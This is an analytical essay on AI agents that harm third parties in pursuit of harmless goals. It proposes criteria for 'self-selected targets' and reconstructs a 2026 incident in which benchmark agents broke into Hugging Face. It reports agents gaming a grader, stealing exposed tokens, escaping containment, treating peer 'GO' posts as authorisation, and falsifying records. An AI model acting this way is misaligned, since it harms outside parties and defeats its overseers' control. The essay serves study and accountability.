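# When an AI Agent Selects Its Own Targets: A Distinct Category of Harm?

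## Agents, the people they work for, and everyone else

An AI agent is an AI model with access to tools that carries out a task over many steps without a human approving each one. People use agents to write software, book travel, answer email and look things up. Occasionally, an agent with a harmless task acts against a person or organisation that nobody mentioned to it, because this helps it finish. It may try to break into a website to get a figure it needs, or deceive a stranger whose approval it needs. Engineers, investigators and courts have reason to care whether such harm deserves its own category, alongside familiar kinds such as criminal hacking and faulty software. The question is hard to discuss without knowing roughly how an agent works, whom it works for and whom else it can affect.

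The word "agent" was vague for years. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, attended a developer conference where every talk used the word but nobody defined it until an employee of the AI company Anthropic described agents as "models using tools in a loop". Willison later favoured a definition that included a purpose, in which an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

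The model in that loop is a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a web page or send an email on its own. A second, ordinary program, which engineers call the harness, gives it a list of tools, such as a web search, a browser, a command line or an email account. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads before it writes again. A conventional chatbot produces one response at a time, whereas an agent, as Live Science's *Why is AI going on a hacking spree?* explains, can plan a series of actions, test its own ideas and keep going without constant human input.

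Suppose an employee of a housing association asks an agent for a copy of an old flood survey. The model reasons briefly that the county probably keeps such surveys online, then requests a search. The harness runs the search and returns the results. The model requests the most likely page, but the page requires a login that the employee does not have. The loop does not determine what happens next. The model could report the obstacle and stop, look for another copy in a university library, draft a polite email to the county archivist, or start guessing passwords. The harness handles each of these as another request to run a tool, unless someone has configured it to refuse.

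The model's written reasoning usually stays on record with its requests and their results, and this record is the best available evidence of why an agent acted as it did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) uses such records to establish when a model had recognised that the system in front of it was real. Investigators who lack them have to guess. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, worked from traces that agents had left on public web services. They found a run of odd queries to a US Department of Education website, but could not tell what the queries were for without seeing the agents' reasoning. Even a full record has limits, because the written reasoning is the model's account of what it is doing rather than a direct record of its computation, and a model can write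 down one reason and act on another.

### The parties to a task

The developer is the company that trained the model. The operator runs the agent and decides which tools it has, which accounts it can use and how long it may work. The user gives it the task. A third party is any person or organisation outside these roles that has not agreed to be acted on. In the flood survey, an AI company is the developer, the housing association's IT department is the operator, the employee is the user, and the county archive is a third party. The archive has invited the public to read the pages it publishes, but not to test its access controls.

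One person or organisation can hold several of these roles. Tuquero (2026) points out in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* that people can set up their own agents by giving a language model tools and instructions. Anyone who does so is both operator and user. OpenAI was developer, operator and user when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, during an internal test in July 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Two organisations can also share a role badly. Anthropic ran some of its tests in an environment built by an outside firm, Irregular, and neither company realised that the machines in it could reach the internet.

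Because these roles are split, it is quite possible that nobody sees everything an agent does. The developer may never learn what the task was. The user has handed over the work to avoid having to watch it. The third party sees only what happens to its own systems, and sometimes misses that too. The organisations that Anthropic managed to reach after its review, for example, had not noticed the intrusions.

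Users leave the means open because that is what makes an agent useful. An employee who had to spell out every permissible step for obtaining a flood survey might as well fetch it themselves. A human assistant would use common knowledge to fill the gaps, and would telephone the archivist without having to be told not to break in. With agents, the trouble starts in those gaps. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) looked across dozens of AI breaches and found that each time, humans set the objective and agents improvised the means. In the most ordinary of its cases, a man in Australia asked his AI assistant to move him up the waitlist for a fitness class, and the agent removed a stranger from the list.

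An operator can write prohibitions into an agent's instructions. In an exercise that went wrong in July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, had not told the agents to refrain from using the open internet against people. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had not been clear that models already trained to behave well needed to be told. Assuming they didn't was reasonable with weaker models. Prohibitions would probably have helped, but they cover only the routes that someone has thought of, and AISI observes that agents explore routes their operators did not intend.

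### Training by reward

A developer first trains a model on an enormous amount of text, from which it learns to predict what comes next. A later stage, reinforcement learning, makes it good at tasks. The model attempts a task many times, and a grader, often another program, gives each attempt a score called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the model so that choices made in high-scoring attempts become more likely and those made in low-scoring attempts become less likely. Over a large collection of tasks, this raises the model's expected score.

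Retrieval tasks are easy to grade by their answers. DeepSearchQA, a set of web-search questions from Google, includes one about which of several southern US states had the most school counsellors in a given school year, relative to the number of students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying. Cable and colleagues think that the agents on the Education Department's website were trying to answer this question, and that someone was grading them on their success. A grader that checks only the name of the state gives the same reward to an agent that read the published table and to one that forced its way into the database. If forcing a way in succeeds more often, this kind of training will reinforce it.

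Developers train models to refuse harmful acts. Maarten Sap, who works on language technologies at Carnegie Mellon University, told Tuquero that developers also train the models behind agents to follow users' instructions, which sometimes conflict with other things people expect, such as staying truthful and not hacking into systems.

Reward also favours persistence, since an attempt that gives up normally scores nothing. Persistence is useful when a task is hard, but it can cause problems when the task is impossible. In its technical report on the Hugging Face case, OpenAI describes a training run from May 2026 in which an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using several online documents. The agent had no internet access and could not open them, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. After reasoning about the problem at length, the agent tried unsuccessfully to get online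 by breaking into an internal software service, one of the few tools it could reach.

A single episode cannot show that reward taught the agent to behave this way, and the wider evidence is suggestive at best. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) traced what looks like agent activity on one web service from simple lookups in November 2025 to attempted break-ins by May and June 2026. They are less sure that the earliest lookups came from the same agents. They write that the escalation is consistent with agents learning the behaviour over one or more training runs, but does not prove it.

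### Flags and sandboxes

Before a model is released to the public, developers and governments want to know what it could do for an attacker. In a security evaluation, evaluators give the model hacking problems and measure how far it gets, so that the developer knows what safeguards it will need on release. Fortune (2026) describes an evaluation run as a single test session in which the model works on a task inside a controlled environment and the evaluator logs its actions for review.

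Many evaluations are capture-the-flag exercises, which human security specialists also use for training. The agent is given a fictional scenario, for instance that it is an employee of a made-up company, and told that a secret string of characters, the flag, is on another machine in the network. It has to break into that machine and retrieve the string. Anthropic does not prescribe a method, and grading only requires checking whether the agent has the string. The break-in is harmless because the owner of the practice machine put it there for this purpose. The agent has permission to break into only that machine and its surroundings in the exercise.

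A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to contain an agent's actions. It is separate from the evaluator's own systems and usually from the public internet. Few sandboxes are completely sealed, because agents need software from outside. OpenAI's test environment let agents install packages through an internal service that stood between them and the internet. AISI left the internet open on purpose, so that agents could download tools and because a capable human attacker would have access to it too. AISI's sandbox therefore protected AISI, and no agent tried to break out of it, but it did not protect anyone outside.

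Evaluators also switch off some of a model's safeguards. A publicly released model normally runs behind classifiers, separate programs that watch for and block dangerous activity. If a classifier stops an attack halfway through a test, the evaluator learns little about what the model can do, and developers have to plan for the model's full ability in case the classifier fails. OpenAI ran its evaluation without classifiers for this reason, and AISI can do the same with other companies' models because those developers treat it as a trusted tester.

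The remaining safeguards vary from test to test. Anthropic says the models in its three incidents kept their safety training, which teaches a model to decline harmful acts. OpenAI had also reduced its models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks. Both arrangements rely mainly on the sandbox to prevent harm, and Anthropic accepts that testing this way is safe only if the containment is adequate.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

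For years, the worry that a machine might pursue its goal by means nobody had approved was based mostly on thought experiments. In the summer and early autumn of 2026, sources with no common interest in reporting real cases did so in quick succession. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion at Hugging Face. In response, Anthropic reviewed its past tests and found that its models had entered the systems of real organisations. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports Meta's disclosure that one of its models had exploited a weakness at another company after a testing error gave it internet access. AISI found that agents in one of its exercises had acted against real people, in one case by inventing identities to win over the maintainer of a public software project. Cable and colleagues, who work outside the laboratories, showed that agents on ordinary data-retrieval tasks had tried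 to break into public websites. Nobody had asked for an attack on any of these outsiders, although in one of Anthropic's cases the fictional target happened to share its name with a real company's web address.

Specialists disagree about how much of this is new. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American, adding that talk of AI "going rogue" can hide the human decisions behind an incident. Her description fits much of what happened in the security tests, but not the agents that were only looking up statistics. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety research company Apollo Research, gives more weight to how agents from several developers kept choosing unauthorised routes when these looked useful. Ciaran Martin, founding chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, complains that people have lumped together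 quite different failures: OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta connected theirs to the internet by accident, and AISI did so deliberately.

If Martin is right, there may be no single category to define. What has to be true before we can say that an agent picked its own victim, and did the agents in these cases understand that their victims were real? Is the harm anything more than misuse, in which a human deliberately uses AI to cause damage? Or is it the old tendency of machine-learning systems to score well in ways their designers did not intend, except that strangers are now harmed? Security teams plan against attackers who have a motive for choosing them, and it is not obvious how they should plan against an agent that attacks them while trying to fill in a spreadsheet. After an attack, investigators have to identify the agent and who was running it. A criminal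 court may have to decide whether anyone is guilty of an intrusion that no human planned, and the victim will want to know who pays for the damage.

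## What it means for an agent to select its own target

An agent has selected its own target when all of these conditions hold:

1. The goal that people gave the agent is harmless in itself.
2. No human named the victim or gave a rule that picks the victim out.
3. The agent picked the party because acting on it serves the goal.
4. The act breaches the party's rights or interests, and the party has not consented.

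*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), an article on legal liability, describes a hypothetical case that meets all four conditions. A householder's AI assistant offers to speed up a slow internet connection, and the householder taps "Yes". The assistant and a swarm of helper agents connect the house through nearby networks, including one that belongs to a defence contractor. Three months later, two FBI agents visit the house. The householder's goal, faster internet, is harmless, and the householder never mentions the neighbours. The AI agents choose the networks because using them improves the connection, and nobody asks the neighbours for permission.

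A goal can be called "harmless in itself" if achieving it would wrong nobody, assuming the person who set the task was right about the circumstances. This includes capture-the-flag exercises, where the agent's task is to break into a computer, because the evaluator expects it to attack only the practice machine. It also includes OpenAI's impossible spreadsheet task, because OpenAI had not meant it to be impossible. Requiring that a harmless route actually existed would exclude every impossible task, even though an agent with no legitimate way to finish is probably the most likely to look for an illegitimate one.

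The condition about naming covers descriptions as well as names. A user who tells an agent to deceive "whoever owns the corner house" has picked the victim without knowing who it is. The condition also covers naming by people outside the task. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a browsing agent that reads an instruction planted in a web page and starts leaking data. The user may be innocent and the task harmless, but whoever planted the text chose the agent's action and often its target.

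An agent selects a target when it picks that target because it expects it to be useful to its goal. If an agent garbles a command and deletes a stranger's files, that is a malfunction, because it did not pick the stranger for any purpose. The agent can be wrong about what is useful and still have made a selection, as when it breaks into an archive to get the flood survey and the survey isn't there.

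Agents routinely pick strangers for harmless dealings, such as hiring a plumber or booking a hotel. A stranger becomes a target only when the agent commits a breach against them. Leaving someone worse off is not enough, since an agent that outbids another buyer at an auction does that without wronging anyone. But a breach can be legal. For example, an agent that invents a persona to win a volunteer's trust may commit no offence, depending on the country, and the volunteer would still have good reason to feel used. Failed attempts count too, since trying to get into someone's account is a breach even if the agent never gets in.

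These conditions suggest a quick test, in which a sensible person reads only the agent's instructions and tries to name the victim they set the agent against. The reader sees everything that humans wrote to steer the agent, including the operator's standing instructions and any planted text, but not the record of what the agent did. If the instruction is "steal the customer list from this company", the reader can name the victim. If it is "steal a customer list from any company with poor security", the reader can only give a description that fits whichever company the agent finds. If it is "get me a copy of the old flood survey", the reader would say that the instruction doesn't set the agent against anyone.

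The reader has to name the party as a victim, not just guess that the agent will deal with it. Someone who knows local government could guess that the county archive has the flood survey, but nothing in the request suggests that the agent would harm the archive. Even a party that the user mentions can be a self-selected target. If a user asks for a table at a particular restaurant and the agent tampers with the restaurant's bookings to free one, the agent has chosen the restaurant as a victim, since the user chose it only as a place to eat. To select its own target, then, the agent must turn somebody into a target, and it often, but not always, finds them as well.

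Predicting that an agent will break in somewhere is different from finding a victim in its instructions. A reader who has followed the news of 2026 might object that a break-in is foreseeable whatever the task. That prediction is useful, but it is based on how agents tend to behave.

### Means and side effects

The doctrine of double effect holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even though causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits Thomas Aquinas with introducing the principle in a discussion of self-defence. In the standard example, a terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will, while a tactical bomber attacks a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die. Both kill the same number of civilians, but only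 the terror bomber's plan depends on their deaths.

The category includes only harm that serves as a means to the agent's goal. Read strictly, this criterion would exclude nearly every case of interest. An agent that breaks into an archive to get a document needs the document, but it does not need the archive to be harmed. The doctrine of double effect has the same problem, since a terror bomber could claim to need the civilians only to look dead until the enemy surrenders. McMahan (1994) notes in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* that such a narrow view of what people intend makes the doctrine "limitlessly permissive".

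The philosopher Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, looked instead at what the person acting wants from the victim. Quinn calls harm direct when it comes at least partly from deliberately involving the victims in something to further one's purpose "precisely by way of their being so involved". The harm itself does not have to serve that purpose. The archive case now fits, because the agent involves the archive's system in its plan and gets the survey by doing so.

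Quinn also separated opportunistic harm, which uses a victim, from eliminative harm, which removes one. We can tell them apart by imagining that the victim had never existed. Without the archive, the flood survey would be harder to get, so breaking in is opportunistic. Without the stranger on the fitness-class waitlist, the man in Australia would already have been one place higher, so removing the stranger was eliminative.

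Quinn argued that direct harm is harder to justify because it carries an offensive presumption that the victim is "available for one's purposes". Reibetanz (1998), in *A problem for the doctrine of double effect*, replied that this explanation condemns too much, since people can do things that seem permissible for the same objectionable reasons. The category doesn't depend on answering this objection, because it borrows the distinction to separate harms that call for different remedies. If an agent's traffic slows down a server as a side effect, extra capacity ends the harm without any change to the agent's behavior. But an agent that needs what is behind a login may respond to a stronger login by looking for another way in, or for another archive.

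Research by Joshua Knobe, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. This bias can affect anyone applying the distinction. For example, an investigator who is angry about an outage may mistake an accident for a plan. It is safer to work out what the agent was trying to do before asking how much damage it did.

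### The roles a victim can play

In the flood-survey case, the county archive holds something the agent needs. A victim can also hold computing power, money or the authority to approve something, as with the software maintainer whom an agent tried to win over in AISI's exercise. Other victims have nothing the agent wants but are in its way. For example, if the agent asks for the survey on a local history forum and a volunteer moderator keeps deleting its posts, the agent might get the moderator suspended by filing false complaints.

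The two roles can look alike. A maintainer who refuses to approve a change seems to be an obstacle, but if nobody else can approve it, the agent needs that maintainer's approval. It therefore has a reason to deceive or pressure the maintainer and no reason to get rid of them.

An agent may target some victims only to reach another victim, even though they neither hold what the task calls for nor block it. It might break into the small firm that maintains the archive's website because the firm's staff can log in to the archive. These victims are probably the hardest to foresee. In this example, the firm's only connection with the flood survey is a maintenance contract that the user has never heard of.

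An agent can also harm an outsider by mistaking it for part of an exercise, for instance by taking a real company's system for the practice machine. The agent chose the system to further its goal, but did not know that it belonged to an outsider, and correcting the mistake might have stopped it. The four conditions do not mention what the agent knew about the victim, so this case counts as selection. That seems right from the company's side, since the agent still broke into its system. The case is different if the instructions contain a name that belongs to a real company, as happened in one of Anthropic's tests. Someone reading the instructions could then have named the victim beforehand, and much of the error lies with the people who wrote the scenario.

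### Comparison with autonomous weapons

Military lawyers have argued for years about machines that select targets, and their definitions sound very similar. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, defines a weapon system as autonomous if it can "select and engage targets" after activation with no further action from its operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses much the same wording, and its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) explains how the selection works. Sensors measure signals such as heat, shape, speed or radar, and the weapon applies force when the readings match a "target profile", a general description of, for instance, a type of military vehicle. According to the ICRC, the user does not choose the specific target and may not know what it is.

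The householder with the slow internet connection did not know the specific target either, but somebody wrote the weapon's target profile. According to *Targeting people* (2019), a paper from the weapons policy group Article 36, the weapon's sensors and software use "pre-encoded profiles of targets" to carry out a human decision to attack.

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, shows that people do much selecting before a weapon does any. To select is to choose among alternatives by some criteria, and in NATO's deliberate targeting process many people apply criteria in turn. Political leaders decide which sets of targets may enter the process. Staff then identify candidates, gather intelligence on them and check whether each is a lawful military objective. Candidates that pass may go on a target list, while other lists cover restricted targets and things that forces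 must not strike. A weapon that compares an object with a profile acts near the end of this process. Sari notes the usual assumption that autonomous weapons do not define their own target sets.

Nobody did any of this for the flood survey, because nobody was planning an attack. The agent worked out what sort of party would be useful, found candidates, settled on one and acted. The ICRC insists that a human always makes the decision to launch an autonomous weapon and carry out the attack. No human made an equivalent decision here, because the person who launched the agent had decided only to obtain a survey.

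The closest official concept is the U.S. Department of Defense's "unintended engagement", which includes the use of force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to target. If a weapon hits a bus because the bus looks like a troop carrier to its sensors, it has misapplied a human's target profile. An agent that breaks into the right archive has not misapplied such a profile, and it may have correctly identified who has the survey.

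Profiles can be loose, so the contrast is partly one of degree. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent to attack a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. If the swarm then hunts for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it has arguably broken the chain of human judgement behind the original choice, although the commander did choose to attack tanks.

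The weapons rules would not cover a research agent in any case, because the U.S. Department of Defense's 2023 directive excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities and systems that are not weapons. These terms may change, since a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update. A week later, the US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of updating the directive quickly.

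### Whether a machine can select anything

Some lawyers would object to the word "selects". Arbel and colleagues quote the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who argued in 2015 that little is gained by pretending that the robots of the time "exhibit anything like intent". On this view, an agent does not pick its victim, and saying that it does distracts from the people who deployed it.

"Select" can mean much less than "intend." For this category, an agent selects a party when its choice depends on the information it holds about that party and about the goal. Engineers can check for this by running the agent again from the same point with one thing changed. If a free copy of the survey is on the open web, the agent should leave the archive alone. If the survey is in a university library instead, any break-in attempts should move to the library. If the task is to translate a letter, the agent should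 have no reason to go after the archive. Models vary from run to run, so one rerun proves little, but over many runs this dependence would show up as a difference in how often the agent goes after the archive.

A landmine fails this test because it explodes when anything triggers it, and changing the goal would not change what it does. The ICRC still counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, because a sensor sets them off without human intervention. The functional sense of "select" is therefore more demanding than the one in military definitions, though it still requires no inner life.

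Arbel and colleagues go further, writing that AI systems make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. They call their argument purely pragmatic and say that it does not depend on the systems being conscious. The category requires even less, since the goal may be entirely the user's, provided that the agent derives from it the subgoal of getting into the archive. Whether an agent selected its own target does not determine who is to blame or whether a court would find intent. A chess program selects its moves by the same standard, and nobody holds the program responsible for them. The people who gave an agent its tools and instructions may still have made the worst mistake.

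### Hard cases

A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian it failed to detect has not selected anyone. The case is less obvious when a car swerves onto the pavement to avoid a collision and hits someone there, because its software has, in a way, chosen who gets hurt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with the trolley problem, in which a bystander diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. The swerve still falls outside the category because the harm is a side effect. The pedestrian contributes nothing to avoiding the collision, and an empty pavement would have served just as well.

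Chocron and colleagues give the example of a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service with requests. The company is not a target here, although Quinn's wording would seem to make the harm direct, since the agent uses the service deliberately and the harm comes from that use. The company offers the service for people to use, so the breach lies in the excessive use, and nothing in the example suggests that the agent needed the excess or took any account of it. If the company set a limit and the agent got round it to have the prices sooner, the breach itself would serve the agent's goal, and the company would be a target.

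Chocron and colleagues sort harmful agents by whether the operator wanted the harm, so they group this agent with one that a company runs to stop customers from leaving. The retention agent discovers that guilt-laden messages reduce cancellations, and it escalates to harassment. The four conditions separate the two agents, because the retention agent reaches its goal by pressuring customers. But its operator had already directed it at those customers, so it didn't find them itself. Like the agent that tampers with the restaurant's bookings, it made a target of someone it was already dealing with, which puts it near the edge of the category.

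Suppose a café owner tells an agent to "get rid of bad reviews", and the agent digs up something embarrassing about one reviewer and threatens to publish it. The instruction has innocent readings, such as answering complaints or reporting fake reviews to the website, but a reader asked whom it is aimed at would probably name the people who wrote the reviews. The owner described the class and the agent chose the individual, as with a weapon given a loose target profile, so this is at best a partial case of self-selection. If the owner had written "improve our rating", the reader would have named nobody, and the same threat would have met all four conditions. It is a little uncomfortable that the classification depends so much on the owner's wording, but the wording is the part of the choice that the owner actually made.

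If a criminal tells an agent to rob any company with weak defences, the agent picks the victim. This is misuse rather than a case of an agent selecting its own target, because the goal is harmful and the criminal supplied the rule for choosing the victim.

An agent preparing a company's accounts might find signs of fraud and report its own user to the police. The user is a party to the task, not a third party, and reporting them does not help finish the accounts. The agent seems to be acting on some other norm from its training, and whether it was right to report the user depends on the evidence of fraud and on what its operator had authorised. By contrast, if an agent is bidding for a contract and sends the police a false report about a rival bidder, it has selected its own target, because the rival is a third party and an obstacle to winning the contract.

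## The Hugging Face intrusion: from a test question to a victim

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of agents picking a victim, because investigators could read what hundreds of the agents wrote during it. Hugging Face noticed the intruders first. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the break-in to an autonomous system of AI agents. Four days later, OpenAI found evidence that the agents were its own. They had been taking a test that had nothing to do with attacking Hugging Face.

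OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. The same day, three outside researchers, two from the nonprofit evaluator METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Their report concentrates on what the agents wrote and how they worked together, while OpenAI's report covers more of the damage and the models' training. The two accounts agree on most of the events but differ on the agents' goals.

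### A test with impossible questions

ExploitGym is a benchmark of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. In each task, the agent has to get the flag by using one particular weakness in a target program. The instructions restricted agents to this weakness and warned that any other approach would fail.

*ExploitGym* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that the best agents at the time solved 157 tasks within two hours. OpenAI let some of its agents run for days, but none of its models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the tasks (22%). Many of these probably have no legitimate answer. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve with the intended weakness, because it is not always easy to tell in advance whether a weakness can be exploited. That is more than the 22%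 that OpenAI's models never solved, perhaps because a model can sometimes get the flag in a way the designers did not intend.

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. Each was supposed to work alone and without internet access. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. OpenAI had left out its product safeguards, which greatly reduced such break-ins in a later test.

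The agents rarely gave up. OpenAI found that they became more likely to join the unauthorised activity as their tasks got harder and their reasoning got longer. Of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved. If OpenAI counted each task once, agents discussed no more than about 15 of the 700 tasks that had known answers. This may be partly because an agent stops once it solves its task, while one that is stuck has days to look around.

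### An earlier guess about Hugging Face

On 13 May, two months before the intrusion, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file for its task. It searched the public web without success, then reasoned that the exercise might have come from Hugging Face. It looked there, using a login token that one of the site's users had accidentally exposed online.

The guess was sensible, since many researchers publish datasets on Hugging Face and the test question could have come from one of them. The agent chose the platform because of what it probably held, but used the user's token only because it was available.

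Other agents used exposed Hugging Face accounts later in May, and OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this activity with the July intrusion. However, the two may be linked indirectly through training. The research model behind most of the July attack was trained while agents had unintended internet access and were leaving each other notes in an internal service. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the model and found that agents probed their surroundings out of bounds more often as the run went on, and that some earned reward for it.

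In late May, an internal team had noticed an agent leaving such notes and using the internet without permission. The people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not realise what the notes meant, and the security tests resumed two days later.

### From a locked dataset to an attack

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible. The weakness affected only data that the target program threw away, so it could never lead to the flag. The agent had noticed that other agents were installing software through the same internal service, and it left a message there asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on what became a shared message board.

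The agents soon had the flags too. One worked out how the benchmark generated them, so the others could produce the right answer for any of their tasks. But agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would check the record of each run and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. OpenAI's grader did not check this, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, and several days of hacking did not improve their scores.

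Instead, they searched for ways to make a cheat look legitimate and for clues about how the grader worked. On 9 July PHASEONE10841 came across a Hugging Face dataset of another model's attempts at CyberGym, a similar benchmark with many of the same tasks. The dataset's owner approved each request for access by hand. The agent asked the board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials.

The next morning an agent called 38148c found some tokens that users had left exposed online and posted them for everyone. OpenAI puts the number at 14, while Wijk and colleagues mention two. For the rest of the day, agents mixed ordinary requests with improper ones. Some tried to open their own accounts or asked for access to private datasets, and a few of the requests succeeded. One agent chose a stolen token for its request because the account behind it looked established and seemed more likely to get approval.

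Early on 11 July, 38148c got Hugging Face's servers to release files that it had no right to see. Only about a fifth of the agents on the board were then involved in the project. After another agent reproduced the result, hundreds switched to it from other work, and participation rose above 90%. That afternoon an agent began running its own commands on the company's servers. Agents eventually ran code on 41 of these servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. By then a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, had stopped running, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish.

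No agent clearly decided, at any point in this sequence, that Hugging Face should be the victim. PHASEONE10841 wanted one dataset. 38148c was looking for credentials because another agent had asked for them. The agent that handed out much of the cheating work on the board had not made Hugging Face a priority. Most of the others came when a way in appeared, although no agent had yet found new evidence that the company held anything useful. Ease of access seems to have mattered at least as much as the original guess.

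The choice still passes the test of reading only the instructions. An ExploitGym task contains the name of a program to attack and a rule about how to attack it. Someone who read the task might think of Hugging Face as a place to look things up, but would have no reason to name it as a victim.

### What the agents hoped to find

In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI wrote that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had inferred that Hugging Face potentially hosted one. Fortune (2026) reported that they had "correctly surmised" where the solutions were, which makes the inference sound more certain than it was. OpenAI's August technical report still describes the agents as wanting to cheat by finding solutions online, and classes this as reward hacking.

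Wijk and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the main motive. They took the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July, and had AI systems label every reason for joining that appeared in each agent's reasoning, so an agent could have several.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, its source code or access to it | 97 |
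| A solution, or the records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI systems had to assign each agent one main motive, they classified about 60% of the agents as trying to understand the grader and about 30% as trying to find solutions or other agents' records.

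These numbers are uncertain because the researchers did not have time to check the labels carefully, and agents that joined at the peak may have differed from those that started the attack. The two leading motives also overlap, since a record of another agent's attempt might contain a solution and might also show how the grader had treated that attempt. JAN183411, the agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, was looking for old records of attempts at its own task, which it considered worth having even if every attempt had failed.

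The inquiry as a whole has similar limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove confidential information from what they published. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done anything worse. They could not question the research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it. They had over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for a person to read.

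They therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. These analysts made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One described an agent's disguised change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the analysts were lying but are not confident that they would have noticed. Some transcripts also contained entries that the agents had falsified, though all the examples the researchers found were small, obvious tests.

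Even with these reservations, the circumstances favour their reading. Many of the agents were already sure that their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to expect a solution anywhere. They also had flags, but lacked a way to get them past the grader they imagined. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published alongside the technical report, still calls looking up solutions a primary driver, but adds that reasoning about the grader kept many agents attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag. By August, then, the two accounts differed mainly in emphasis.

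The difference still matters to anyone in Hugging Face's position. If agents are looking for solutions, keeping test answers off a platform should make it less attractive. But an agent trying to understand a grader may attack a platform for something the platform never had. Some agents thought that Hugging Face might host part of the grader or even the practice machines, and Wijk and colleagues could not work out why. One agent asked others to search the company's network for a connection to the practice machines, though it acknowledged there probably wasn't one, and they found nothing.

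### Why so many agents joined

About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined the attack, some perhaps only briefly. The other attackers, roughly 200, must have reached the board less than four hours before the attack began or while it was going on. Agents that arrived during the attack usually joined it very quickly.

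The 90% figure applies to agents that had found the board and stayed, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI's agents behave in general. Tens of thousands of others were working on the same benchmark, and most never appeared on the board. Those that did were mostly stuck, and many had found it while looking for a way to cheat.

Wijk and colleagues checked samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often acknowledged that they, or the agents around them, were doing something unintended. They found no agent that had concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of its task. Ignorance therefore does not explain why they joined. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one agent wrote. Another noted that the attack was outside its intended scope but carried on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Neither the impossibility of the task nor the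 participation of other agents has any bearing on whether Hugging Face had agreed to the intrusion.

The way the board worked strengthened the second reason, that others were doing it. Hundreds of agents shared the same tools and needed rules to avoid getting in each other's way. They claimed pieces of work and posted HOLD to make others wait, VETO to object and GO to proceed. These signals helped the agents coordinate, but some began to treat them as permission.

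OpenAI describes an agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped, reasoning that its instructions covered the practice target, not an outside company. Another agent then posted GO with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as "GO authorization" and went ahead, though neither agent had the right to authorise an attack on Hugging Face. A third agent, which had obtained credentials for a cloud service, noted that the board had not forbidden using them outside Hugging Face and took this to mean that it was free to see what they gave access to. A fourth announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and proceeded when nobody answered in time.

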